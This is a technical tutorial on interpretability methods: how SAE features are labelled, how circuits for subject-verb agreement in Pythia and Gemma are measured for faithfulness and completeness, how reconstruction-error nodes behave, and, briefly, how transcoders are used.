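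Automatic labels can be very different. On Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, the label for the Gemma number tracker discussed above was written by the language model GPT-4o mini and is about "specific numeric values" in sports statistics, legal documents and scientific findings. Neuronpedia's list of the tokens the feature promotes most consists mainly of code fragments and has no English verbs such as "are" or "have". It does include the Chinese for "respectively" and an Indonesian word for two people together, which suggest plurality. But the list shows only the feature's direct influence on the output. Because the feature sits in the middle of the model, it could also promote plural verbs through later features.

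The same page shows that the feature is active on 1.8% of tokens. The words in plural noun phrases probably make up more of ordinary text than that. If so, the feature is active on only some plural noun phrases, perhaps those in particular contexts, and both labels could be partly right. Annotators who look only at the strongest examples can't see the plural noun phrases on which the feature is inactive. To find them, they need to sample plural noun phrases independently of the feature and check how often it is active on them.

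Error nodes don't have features to label, so the researchers grouped them mainly by position. In Pythia, four of the nine nodes in the group that detects the start of a phrase or clause are error nodes, and there is no evidence about what those four respond to.

### Telling a clause detector from a "that" detector

A feature labelled "relative-clause detector" might just respond to the word "that". Both descriptions predict the same activity on "The girls that the teacher sees" and on most similar text, so reading more examples of this kind won't show which is right. The feature might also mark any phrase or clause attached to a noun, which would fit the overlap between relative clauses and prepositional phrases.

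The word "that" also introduces clauses that aren't relative clauses. *Fine-tuning a Subtle Parsing Distinction Using a Probabilistic Decision Tree* (2022) contrasts "the man that I saw" with "the fact that I saw a man". In the first phrase, "man" is what I saw, so the clause has a gap where its object would be. In the second, the clause is complete and states what the fact is. The paper calls this kind of clause a noun complement clause.

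These prompts would distinguish the three descriptions. The table shows whether the feature should be active on the word in bold:

| Prompt | Responds to "that" | Marks a relative clause | Marks anything attached to a noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girls **that** the teacher sees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The girls **who** the teacher sees | No | Yes | Yes |
| The girls **the** teacher sees | No | Yes | Yes |
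| The girls **near** the teacher | No | No | Yes |
| The fact **that** the teacher sees the girls | Yes | No | Yes |
| The girls said **that** the teacher | Yes | No | No |

"Girls" and "fact" are better choices than "claims" for the noun before "that", because "girls" strongly favours a relative clause and "fact" a complement clause. "The claims that the teacher" can continue as either a relative clause ("makes") or a complement clause ("sees the girls"). Pythia and Gemma process text from left to right, so the feature's value on "that" can depend only on "that" and the words before it, which don't determine the kind of clause. For a noun like "claims", the researcher would have to look for a difference later in the sentence.

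Each prompt should also have singular and plural versions where the grammar allows, because the features in this circuit vary with the subject's number. A feature might be active on every "that" but stronger after plural nouns, in which case "that detector" and "number carrier" would both be incomplete labels. Adding "The girls **and** the teacher" would show whether the number difference appears on any word after a plural noun. Swapping the feature's values between the two versions would show whether it also affects the verb in the new sentences.

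Marks and colleagues don't report a comparison like this, though their two circuits provide part of the answer. Features that detect both prepositions and relative clauses can't be responding only to "that", since "near" activates them too. Features labelled simply "relative pronouns" still might be, and it remains unclear whether any of the shared features can tell a relative clause from a complement clause.

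The table's third row also leads to a prediction about agreement. If the pathway through the boundary detectors depends on the word "that", it should weaken or disappear in "The girls the teacher sees", and the model should rely more on the direct pathway. The model's preference for "have" over "has" should then be smaller without "that". Linzen and colleagues' LSTM made far more errors on sentences of this kind. But a smaller preference in Pythia could have other causes, so the test would also have to measure how much number information still passes through the word after "girls".

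## Measuring whether a circuit is faithful and complete

Researchers test how much a circuit contributes to a model's behavior by running the model twice. They measure faithfulness with only the circuit active, and completeness with only the circuit disabled. These tests are needed because clear labels don't show how much the circuit contributes.

### The two formulas

Let $m(C)$ be the average verb score over the test sentences when researchers mean-ablate every node outside circuit $C$. Marks and colleagues use this formula:

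$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with every node at its average. The empty circuit gets no information about the particular sentence, so subtracting its score removes any preference the model would have anyway. Completeness applies the same formula to the rest of the model:

$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

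An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a lower score means a more complete circuit.

In this invented example, the score is the log-probability difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms:

| What runs normally | Average score | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 3.0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0 |
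| Circuit A only | 2.3 | Faithfulness 0.75 |
| Everything except A | 0.48 | Completeness 0.10 |
| Circuit B only | 2.3 | Faithfulness 0.75 |
| Everything except B | 2.16 | Completeness 0.70 |

The two circuits are equally faithful, but the model depends little on B. If effects were additive, the two results for a circuit would sum to 1 and the second measurement would be unnecessary. B's results sum to 1.45, so some of the number information must travel both inside and outside the circuit. That could happen if the plural marking on "girls" reached "sees" both directly and through "that", and either route was enough alone.

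*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests circuits of neurons on 16 story prompts by measuring how much of the predicted word's probability remains. Circuits of 20 neurons kept at least 95% of that probability on 14 of the 16 prompts, but removing them eliminated 80% of it on only 11. For some words, such as "mirror", a small circuit reproduced the prediction, yet the model made much the same prediction without it.

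A low completeness score is also weak evidence on its own. All the information about the subject's number has to pass through the last residual stream at "sees", so removing a few number features there could destroy the verb preference. A circuit of only those features would be complete by this measure without explaining how the information got there. Marks and colleagues found that removing only a few nodes from their feature circuits eliminated the models' preference for the correct verb. This is an impressive demonstration of control, but it doesn't show that the earlier parts of the graph are complete.

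### What a faithfulness of 0.21 means

Marks and colleagues report that about 100 nodes explain most of Pythia-70M's performance and about 500 explain most of Gemma-2-2B's, both on sentence pairs that weren't used to find the circuits. Jafari and colleagues also needed about 100 features in Pythia with their own attribution method, though they used the same dictionaries. These circuits include error nodes.

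The two labelled circuits are smaller, and each has a faithfulness of only 0.21. Two differences may explain why, for Pythia, 86 nodes recover only a fifth of the performance while about 100 recover most of it. The figure of about 100 is an average over four sentence structures, and agreement across a relative clause may need more nodes than the others. The evaluation also skips the early part of the model, where many of the 86 nodes are, so the two counts may not cover the same layers.

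A faithfulness score of 0.21 means that the circuit moves the average verb score 21% of the way from its value for the empty circuit to its value for the full model. Suppose the empty circuit has no preference and the full model has a verb score of 3.0, which makes the correct verb about 20 times as likely as the wrong one. The circuit's verb score would then be 0.63, which makes the correct verb only 1.9 times as likely. This average could come from a weak preference for the correct verb in every sentence, or from matching the full model on about a fifth of the sentences and having no preference on the rest, so the faithfulness score does not measure accuracy or the share of sentences explained.

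A faithfulness of 0.21 supports the modest claim that these nodes carry enough information about number to shift the model toward the correct verb form on average, but not the claim that Pythia's agreement works mostly through the two labelled pathways. The missing 79% need not come from a different mechanism, because the node threshold removes many weak features, some of which may be plural-noun features like those in the graph. Researchers could check this by lowering the threshold until faithfulness reached 0.8, then labelling a random sample of the added nodes. If most of them fit the existing groups, the small circuit would be a fair summary of the large one.

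### The untested first third

Marks and colleagues ignore the first third of each circuit when they measure faithfulness, because early nodes are often specific to particular words. If "pilots" didn't appear in the examples used to find the circuit, the circuit has no feature for that word, and ablating the early layers would lower its faithfulness score even if it had the right structure.

The score therefore provides no evidence about those early nodes. In Pythia-70M, the first third probably means the embeddings and the first two of the six layers. Deleting every node in that part of the graph, or adding a thousand irrelevant ones, would not change the score. The noun-number detectors start in the embeddings, so a large part of the explanation of how the model processes "girls" goes untested.

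Solinsky and Pakhomov fill some of this gap for Pythia with patching experiments, in which they changed plural features in the first MLP layer and saw the verb features change. But they used different dictionaries, so their results don't validate the particular nodes in this graph. A direct test could hold out combinations of words instead of the words themselves. If "athlete" and "manager" had appeared only in separate sentences during the search, the test could use "The athlete that the manager likes" and ablate the early layers too.

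### Mean, zero or patched values

The replacement value determines what the rest of the model contributes during the test. Take a plural feature outside the circuit, with strength 2 on "girls" and 0 on "girl":

| Replacement | Value on "girls" | Value on "girl" | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | No information about number |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | Both nouns look singular |
| Patched from the other prompt | 0 | 2 | Each noun has the wrong number |

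Zero ablation, like the zero baseline described earlier, affects even features that are the same in both prompts. A circuit then has to include the components that predict a verb at all, whereas under mean ablation it only needs those that determine the verb's number. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude from cases like this that the ablation method partly defines the task. Arora and colleagues use mean ablation for their main agreement results and note that zeros may produce activations the model never normally has.

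Patched values make the test harder because everything outside the circuit pushes the model towards the wrong verb. Suppose the model's score is 3, half of it passes through the circuit, and all effects add up. With mean ablation, the circuit scores 1.5 and the empty circuit 0, so faithfulness is 0.5. With patched values, the two halves cancel and the circuit scores 0, but the empty circuit scores −3, so faithfulness is (0 + 3)/(3 + 3), which is also 0.5. Some studies divide the circuit's score by the model's without subtracting the empty circuit's score, which would give 0.5 with mean ablation and 0 with patched values.

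Miller and colleagues used that simpler ratio to re-examine a well-known GPT-2 circuit for naming the person who receives something. The original study had reported a faithfulness score of 87%. Other reasonable settings gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score, while ablating every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies lowered it. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination of settings.

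Subtracting a baseline doesn't make the problem go away when effects don't add up. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* does subtract one, and reports these scores for four circuits on the same naming task in GPT-2 Small:

| How researchers found the circuit | Mean | Patched | Learned constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, which tests and removes edges one by one | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
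| Integrated gradients for edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The patched values come from prompts with three different names, and the learned constants are optimised to disturb the model's output as little as possible. The Edge Pruning circuit looks almost perfect with patched values but badly wrong with averages. A difference of 0.1 between two papers' scores therefore means very little unless the papers used the same method.

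A score above 1 means that the circuit favors the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. This happens when the nodes outside the circuit on balance favor the wrong answer. Because the circuit is meant to reproduce the model, the ideal score is 1, and 1.486 is almost as far from it as 0.5 is.

### Which average to use

The result of mean ablation depends on the set of sentences used to compute the average. Marks and colleagues average separately at each position, so a node on the second word takes its average value on second words. This preserves the information that the second word is a noun. If the plural feature above had a value of 1 on the subject and 0 elsewhere, averaging over all five words of a prompt would give every position the same unnatural value of 0.2.

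The set also needs equal numbers of singular and plural subjects. If all of them were plural, the feature's average would be 2, and ablating it on a plural noun would change nothing. The empty circuit would then score about as well as the full model on plural test sentences, and the formula would divide by nearly zero. The size of the set can also matter. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts.

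The order of averaging and dividing also matters. Suppose the model scores 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, the circuit scores 3 and 1, and the baseline is zero. Dividing the average scores gives 2/2.05, or 0.98. Averaging the two ratios, 0.75 and 10, gives 5.4. Marks et al. and Arora et al. divide the averages, which is safer because a single sentence with a tiny model score can't dominate the result. In tests by Miller et al., some individual prompts gave results in the tens of thousands of percent.

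### Averages that hide failures

Dividing the averages has its own weakness, since errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a model has a side route that copies the attractor's number to the verb. That helps when the attractor matches the subject and hurts when it doesn't. A circuit that leaves out this route might give these invented scores, again with a baseline of zero:

| Attractor | Model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
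|---|---|---|---|
| Same number as the subject | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Opposite number | 2 | 3 | 1.50 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |

The circuit's overall score is perfect even though it omits the attractor's influence, which is what makes the hard sentences hard. The relative-clause circuits are vulnerable to this problem because the search can't find nodes that carry only the attractor's number.

A circuit like this would also fail to reproduce the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* measures how often a circuit's answer matches the model's on the naming task. The circuit found by hand, which had a faithfulness of 0.956, matched the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Errors barely affect the average because they are rare, with only 225 in a later test set of 26,000 prompts. On that set, adding 63 nodes (attention heads at particular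 positions) raised the match rate on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered it on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. The equivalent test for subject-verb agreement would use sentences where the model chooses the wrong verb after an opposite-number attractor.

A feature circuit can also lack the most important feature for a particular word. Researchers gave a two-billion-parameter Gemma model prompts that spelled out the first letters of a few words and then asked for the first letter of a word starting with E. They used a 16,000-feature dictionary for the residual stream at layer 5. Averaged over 5,000 prompts, two features had about ten times the estimated effect of any other, so a small circuit would probably keep only those two. On about 20% of the prompts, however, a different feature had the largest effect, as it did for "Env".

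Searching for features with directions similar to the two main ones would rarely have found the missing features. The missing feature had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either main feature in only 6% of the failures, compared with nearly a quarter of all features in the dictionary, which is about what random directions would give in a space of this size. The 20% is the share of prompts whose top feature would be missing from a two-feature circuit. The researchers estimated effects with gradients and didn't run that circuit, so they didn't measure the share of prompts it would get wrong. Still, a plural-noun circuit could easily have the same gap, with a general feature for most nouns and a separate one for a few words. The average effect of the separate feature would be too small to pass the threshold.

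### Testing the nodes doesn't test the arrows

Marks and colleagues measure faithfulness by ablating nodes. They leave every connection between the remaining nodes in place, including those below the edge threshold, so changing the arrows in the Pythia graph would not change its faithfulness of 0.21. The score therefore supports the choice of nodes but not the two pathways, which are claims about how the nodes connect.

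A circuit's accuracy can depend heavily on whether the test keeps only the chosen edges or all the outgoing edges of the chosen nodes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for copying a repeated sequence. Keeping all the outgoing edges raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) removes individual edges between SAE features, but only in a linear approximation of the model, so the edges that matter in the approximation may not be the ones that matter in the model itself.

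More than one circuit may pass an edge test. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted agreement circuits from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different edges, but each mostly worked on the words used to extract the others, and the part that most of them shared recovered nearly all of the accuracy. Two agreement circuits with different edges may therefore describe the same mechanism. The nodes in these circuits were much coarser than SAE features, so feature circuits might differ more.

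Ablation doesn't test whether the nodes' labels are right either. A stricter method, causal scrubbing, replaces a node's value with its value from another input that should be equivalent if the researchers' explanation is right. If a node on "girls" represents only "plural noun", its value on "doctors" in another sentence should work equally well. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that even part of this test was much harder to pass than mean ablation, and uses mean ablation as an imperfect compromise.

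### Scoring many circuit sizes

A single faithfulness score also depends on where researchers set the node threshold. *MIB*, the interpretability benchmark, therefore measures faithfulness $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and combines the results in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $k$ is the circuit's share of the model's edges. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher for circuits that do the task well, so a faithfulness of 1.3 counts for more than 1. CMD (circuit-model distance) measures how far the circuits are from the model in either direction, so a faithfulness of 1.3 is as bad as 0.7, and the best CMD is 0. CMD is better suited to studying how a model handles agreement. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) also uses both measures.

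Random circuits have a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75 in the benchmark, about what the formula gives if circuits are useless at every size up to half the model. The best methods often score below 0.1. But circuits larger than half the model account for half of the score's weight, while circuits containing up to 2% of the model account for only a fiftieth. A method can therefore have a low CMD even if every circuit it finds that is small enough to interpret performs poorly. The benchmark also has no agreement task, so it can help in choosing a method but can't be used to validate a particular agreement circuit.

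### A checklist for judging a reported score

- **Size:** Check that the score belongs to the circuit with the labels, not to a larger one from the same paper.
- **Formula:** Find out whether the researchers subtracted the empty circuit's score, and whether they averaged before dividing.
- **Replacement values:** Look for the type of ablation. For mean ablation, also look for the sentences behind the average, their balance of singular and plural, and whether each position has its own average.
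- **Skipped layers:** Treat any layer that ran without ablation as untested.
- **Edges:** If the explanation depends on a pathway, look for a test that removed the edges outside it.
- **Test words:** Check which nouns and verbs also appeared in the search, since new combinations of familiar words are an easier test than new words.
- **Error nodes:** Ask how much of the score remains without them.
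- **Completeness:** Expect a result for the model without the circuit, and a comparison with removing the same number of random nodes.
- **Spread:** Look for separate results for singular and plural subjects and for matching and opposite attractors, along with the worst sentences.
- **Mistakes:** Check whether the circuit chooses the wrong verb in the sentences where the model does.

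## Dealing with what the dictionary fails to reconstruct

Of the 86 nodes in Pythia's relative-clause circuit, 17 are error nodes, which contain whatever the dictionary leaves out of an activation. An error node is a whole vector rather than a single direction, so annotators can't label it as they label features, and patching it replaces all of its numbers at once. Although Marks and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper that errors account for only 1–15% of the variance in the activations, the circuits depend heavily on some of these errors.

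### How a small error can carry a large effect

Variance counts every direction in an activation equally, while the choice of verb depends on only a few of them. If $g$ is the gradient of the verb score, changing an activation by $\Delta x$ changes the score by about $g \cdot \Delta x$, which splits into a part for the features and a part for the error:

$$g \cdot \Delta x = \sum_i (g \cdot v_i)\,\Delta f_i + g \cdot \Delta\epsilon$$

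The last term can be most of the total even if the error vector is short.

Suppose activations on nouns have two coordinates. The first is 5 for people and −5 for objects, and the second is 1 for plurals and −1 for singulars. If all four kinds of noun are equally common, the variance is 25 + 1 = 26. The dictionary has one feature for each of "person", "object", "plural" and "singular", and training used an L1 penalty with λ = 1.6. As explained earlier, this penalty takes λ/2 = 0.8 off the strength of every active feature. This is the result for "girls":

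| | Person or object | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 5 | 1 |
| Reconstruction | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Error | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The squared error is 1.28, or 4.9% of the variance. If the verb score is 1.5 times the second coordinate, replacing "girls" with "girl" changes the score by 3.0, and 2.4 of that (80%) goes through the error. The penalty reduced both features by the same amount, but that was 16% of the "person" feature and 80% of the "plural" feature.

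A JumpReLU dictionary with the same λ would keep "person" at its full strength of 5 and drop "plural", because the squared strength of "plural" is 1, which is less than 1.6. The error would then be only 3.8% of the variance but would account for the whole effect on the verb. λ is exaggerated here, but the same thing can happen in a real dictionary if grammatical number is a weak part of the activation and later layers respond to it strongly.

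The Pythia dictionaries show that explained variance can be a poor guide to how well a reconstruction preserves the model's predictions. In the residual stream, Marks and colleagues' SAE for layer 0 explains 92% of the variance, and inserting its reconstruction raises the model's loss by 0.24. The SAE for layer 3 explains 96%, yet it raises the loss by 0.58, which means the typical probability of the correct next token falls by about 44%. In the same table, the layer-3 SAE is listed as recovering 95% of the loss. That figure is high only because the baseline sets the whole residual stream to zero, which must raise the loss by about 12.

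*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log, reports that at a fixed sparsity, an SAE can explain a higher share of variance in larger models while preserving the model's behaviour less well. It recommends judging an SAE mainly by its effect on behaviour. For agreement, the most relevant measure is how much of the model's preference between verb forms remains when the SAE's reconstruction errors are left out.

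### Removing the error nodes

Marks and colleagues tested whether other features could replace the error nodes by plotting faithfulness against circuit size for three kinds of feature circuit: with all error nodes, without the attention and MLP error nodes, and without any error nodes. The height at which each curve levels off matters more than how fast it rises. If a circuit without error nodes needs more nodes but eventually reaches the same faithfulness, other features can replace the errors. If its curve levels off lower, adding more features from the same dictionary won't make up the difference.

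Removing residual-stream errors severely disrupts both models and lowers the maximum faithfulness a circuit can reach. Removing attention and MLP errors does less damage. The claim that about 100 nodes explain most of Pythia's performance therefore depends on keeping the residual-stream errors in the circuit.

Reconstruction errors generally do more harm in the residual stream, and they can compound because there is a dictionary after every layer. If each dictionary kept 90% of the number signal and nothing restored what was lost, 66% would remain after the last four layers of Pythia, but only 17% after the last 17 layers of Gemma.

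The errors alone are not enough to produce agreement, though. In Marks and colleagues' completeness test, ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the verb preference even with every error left in place. Agreement needs both the features and the errors, which suggests that number information passes back and forth between them.

### Where the errors matter in Gemma

One group looked for that exchange in Gemma-2-2B, using Marks and colleagues' relative-clause sentences and the Gemma Scope dictionaries. They describe their results as preliminary. They first confirmed that removing residual errors hurts much more than removing attention and MLP errors, then studied only the residual errors. They estimated effects with attribution patching, which agreed closely with exact patching for these nodes.

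Some sentences had faithfulness scores far outside the range from 0 to 1, which is the problem described earlier with averaging the ratios for individual sentences. The group therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 sentences with a verb score above 4, where the model makes the correct verb at least 55 times as likely as the wrong one. On these, the average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half the sentences and failed almost completely on the rest.

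The filter makes the averages more trustworthy, but it also removes the sentences that are hard for Gemma, so the rest of the results apply only to sentences where the model is confident.

In "The girls that the assistants hate", the important errors are on "that" and "hate", and the largest are on "hate". The published Gemma graph has a pattern there that caught the group's attention:

1. Attention brings the subject's number to the last word at around layer 16.
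2. The error at layer 17 has the largest effect of any error node and feeds directly into a "plural subject" feature at layer 18, the most important feature up to that point.
3. After layer 18, the effects of the errors drop sharply and they stop influencing features.

The group suspected that the errors contain partly formed versions of the features that appear at layer 18. This could happen through cross-layer superposition, in which several layers each contribute part of one feature. A dictionary trained on a single layer might detect the feature only once all the parts are present, leaving the earlier parts in the error.

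### Repairing the damage

To test this, the group mean-ablated the residual errors on the last word at every layer except the final two. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then set selected features back to the values they have in the undamaged model, choosing the features with the largest estimated effects in each layer:

| Features restored on the last word | Result |
|---|---|
| The top feature at layer 18 | No improvement |
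| Up to 25 features per layer, through layer 18 | Faithfulness up to about 0.6 |
| The same, through layer 19 | About 0.75–0.9, depending on the version of the experiment |
| The top 3 features per layer, layers 16–21 | Full recovery |

The first row rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which the errors matter only because they build the one "plural subject" feature. The other rows show that restoring a small set of features in layers 18 to 21 is enough to repair the damage. Restoring layers 16 and 17 contributed little. The results were similar when the group also ablated the errors on "that", as long as they also restored attention and MLP features.

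This is weaker evidence for cross-layer superposition than it may seem. The restored values come from the undamaged model, so they already include whatever the errors contributed. Restoring the correct value of a plural feature late in the computation should repair almost any earlier loss of number information, whatever the cause. The group accepts that a successful repair can't confirm their hypothesis. A useful comparison would ablate ordinary features in the same layers, chosen to do as much damage as ablating the errors, and test whether the same restoration repairs that damage too. If it does, the repair shows where number information ends up but not what the errors contain.

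The group also ablated errors in short runs of layers without restoring anything. Among runs of four layers, ablating the errors in layers 14–17 had the largest effect, and runs starting at layer 18 or later had very little effect. Ablating the errors in layers 11–18 together lowered faithfulness to about 0.3. This fits the idea that the errors have their effect before the main number features appear. However, other parts of a model can compensate for an ablated component, so a small effect doesn't prove that the component was unimportant.

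Some results are hard to explain. Setting the errors to zero did more damage than setting them to their averages, but restoring features helped the model recover better from zeroing. Ablating fewer errors sometimes made the restored model worse. The error at layer 24 pushes the model towards the wrong verb, and no set of restored features could make up for losing the error at layer 25, the last layer. Cross-layer superposition was not meant to explain the errors at these two layers, since a feature should be complete by then.

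### Where the crosscoder attempt stopped

A more direct test needs a dictionary that covers several layers, such as a crosscoder. It reads the activations from all of those layers, produces one shared list of active features, and reconstructs every layer from that list. Each feature has a separate vector for each layer, and the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present there. If a plural feature's vector were longest at layer 18 but already had some length at layers 14 to 17, that feature could be what the single-layer dictionaries had left in the error.

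The group tried to train a crosscoder for Gemma, but many of its features never became active and the training curves were poor, so they stopped before analysing any agreement features. They propose that someone else train a crosscoder covering layers 11–19, find the features that match the important SAE features at layers 18 and 19, and check whether their lengths in earlier layers follow the effects of the error nodes. The final step would be to restore only those features and see whether this works better than restoring the features with the largest effects.

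Even a good match would leave some doubt, because one layer could produce a plural feature at low strength and later layers could amplify it. The lengths would then grow in the same way, even though no feature was split across layers.

The group also tested whether the errors contain combinations of simpler features, such as "either Alice made this statement or it is true, but not both". They trained linear probes on activations from layer 19, and at first the probes worked better on the errors than on the reconstructions. But probes for the simple features also worked better on the errors. The probes had also worked better on the errors than on the full residual stream, but this difference disappeared when the group trained them in a better way. These results therefore give little evidence about what the errors contain.

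### Four explanations for the errors

**The dictionary misses ordinary features.** The group doubts this explanation because agreement is so common in text that about a dozen dictionaries in a row shouldn't all miss the same feature. But a dictionary can miss a common feature if the feature is weak. In the example with people and objects, the JumpReLU dictionary drops grammatical number even though every noun has it. If number is weak on the last word until layer 18, the dictionaries before that layer could all miss it for the same reason.

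Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give broader evidence that errors contain missing features. They studied dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, and fitted a linear map that predicts each error from the original activation. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the dictionary. This predictable part shrinks as dictionaries get wider, as expected if it contains features that a larger dictionary would learn. Their extrapolation suggests some predictable error would remain even with an extremely wide dictionary.

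On the cross-layer account, a feature is spread over several layers. Engels and colleagues tested a related idea by predicting the errors at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from the reconstructions of the components that feed into that layer. These reconstructions explained at most about 10% of the variance in the error. If earlier dictionaries had already captured most of the missing information, the figure should be higher. But a small share of the variance could still contain most of the information about grammatical number. The result also isn't evidence against cross-layer features that the earlier dictionaries missed too.

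**Some of the structure isn't linear.** A dictionary can only add up directions, so it can't represent everything if the model also uses curved or otherwise nonlinear structure. Engels and colleagues found that, in the middle layers they studied, widening the dictionary at a fixed sparsity left the part of the error that their linear map couldn't predict at about the same size. A new SAE trained on this part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. These gaps are small, so they are only weak evidence that the two parts differ in kind. The nonlinear part isn't harmless noise, since both parts increased the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

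**Removing the errors may push activations outside their normal range.** The model could then fail even if the errors contain little information about number. Early experiments on GPT-2 Small seemed to support this explanation. Replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as moving it the same distance in a random direction.

But changes in many random directions may barely affect the model's output. If real activations used only half the dimensions of the space, about half of a random change (measured by squared length) would fall in the unused half. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the comparison with better-chosen random directions, and the effect of SAE errors no longer looked abnormally large.

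Damage of this kind can't fully explain agreement. Like the features on "that", an error node enters the circuit only if its value varies with the subject's number. The error nodes must therefore carry some number information, though the rest of the damage from ablating them could have another cause.

### Tests that would separate them

Each explanation predicts something different about the error at, for example, layer 17 of Gemma:

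| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Missing features | A wider dictionary at layer 17, or one with more active features, finds a number feature, and the error's effect on the verb shrinks |
| Features spread over layers | Better dictionaries for layer 17 alone don't help, but a crosscoder finds a feature whose length follows the errors' effects |
| Nonlinear structure | The effect on the verb stays in the part of the error that a linear map can't predict |
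| Activations outside their normal range | Taking the error from another sentence with the same subject number does about as much damage as mean ablation |

The first test is a good place to start because it may not require any training. Gemma Scope has several dictionaries for each location, which differ mainly in how many features are active on average. Marks and colleagues used the ones with averages closest to 100. An analyst could trace the circuit again using dictionaries with more active features and see whether the errors' share of the effect falls.

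For the third test, the analyst would split each error as Engels and colleagues did, then patch the two parts separately and measure the verb score. The fourth test needs both singular and plural donor sentences. For example, the analyst could replace the error on "sees" in "The girls that the teacher sees" with the error from a sentence about one doctor in one run and from a sentence about several doctors in another. If only the singular donor weakens the preference for "have", the error carries information about grammatical number. If both weaken it equally, the cause is probably the mismatch between the donor error and the rest of the activation.

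More than one explanation could be right. A weak plural feature might account for most of the effect at layer 17, while the error at layer 25 has a different cause.

### What an analyst can do about errors

Researchers usually keep the error nodes and report how much of the effect they carry. This is enough to support claims about individual features, such as "this plural feature influences the verb", but not the claim that the labelled features explain the behaviour, because part of the circuit remains uninterpreted. Transcoder-based attribution graphs have the same limitation because they also contain error nodes.

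The error terms' share of the total effect should be computed from absolute effects, since positive and negative effects can cancel. Summing absolute effects across layers still counts the same information repeatedly as it moves through the residual stream, so it helps to also report the same circuit's faithfulness with all error terms included, with only the attention and MLP error terms removed, and with all error terms removed.

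If the circuit still works with all the errors removed, it supports a stronger claim. A faithfulness of 0.8, for example, would show that the chosen features can produce most of the verb preference by themselves, at least in the layers tested. A low score is harder to interpret because either missing information or abnormal activations could cause it. Restoring late features by hand, as in the Gemma experiments, can show where the damage takes effect, but the resulting score doesn't measure the faithfulness of the original circuit.

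The third choice is to retrain the dictionary. In the first version of their paper, Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes generally accounted for a smaller share of the effect in circuits from better SAEs, and suggested using that share to measure SAE quality. An analyst who uses this measure should also report how many features are active per token, since a dictionary can reduce its errors by activating hundreds of features.

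Another approach is to change the training objective. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues designed a method to find features that matter to the network's output, because ordinary SAEs may learn more about the structure of the data than about the network's computation. The benefit for circuits is uncertain. Lee and Heimersheim found that changing activations along end-to-end features didn't affect GPT-2's output more than changing them along ordinary SAE features.

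A new dictionary also requires a new circuit, because its features may divide information about grammatical number differently. The old labels and faithfulness scores don't carry over, so the analyst has to trace and test the graph again. If a plural feature then carries an effect that used to go through an error node, that is good evidence that the old dictionary missed that feature.

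## Tracing grammatical dependencies with transcoders and attribution graphs

An edge between SAE features in different layers usually runs through an MLP layer, where the effect of a change depends on its size. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate the edges with gradients. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders to build attribution graphs, which are feature circuits for a single prompt. The edges have exact values as long as the attention patterns stay fixed. This is a serious restriction for studying agreement, because a model uses attention to pick out the subject from the other nouns.

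### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE takes in a vector and rebuilds the same vector. A per-layer transcoder takes in the vector $h_\ell$ that enters the MLP at layer $\ell$ and predicts the vector $m_\ell$ that comes out. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, write this in two steps:

$$z_\ell = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{m}_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell} z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

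Here $z_\ell$ is the list of feature strengths, and $\sigma$ sets the weak ones to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream.

In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and for every later one. The prediction for layer $\ell'$ adds up the contributions of all the features so far:

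$$\hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

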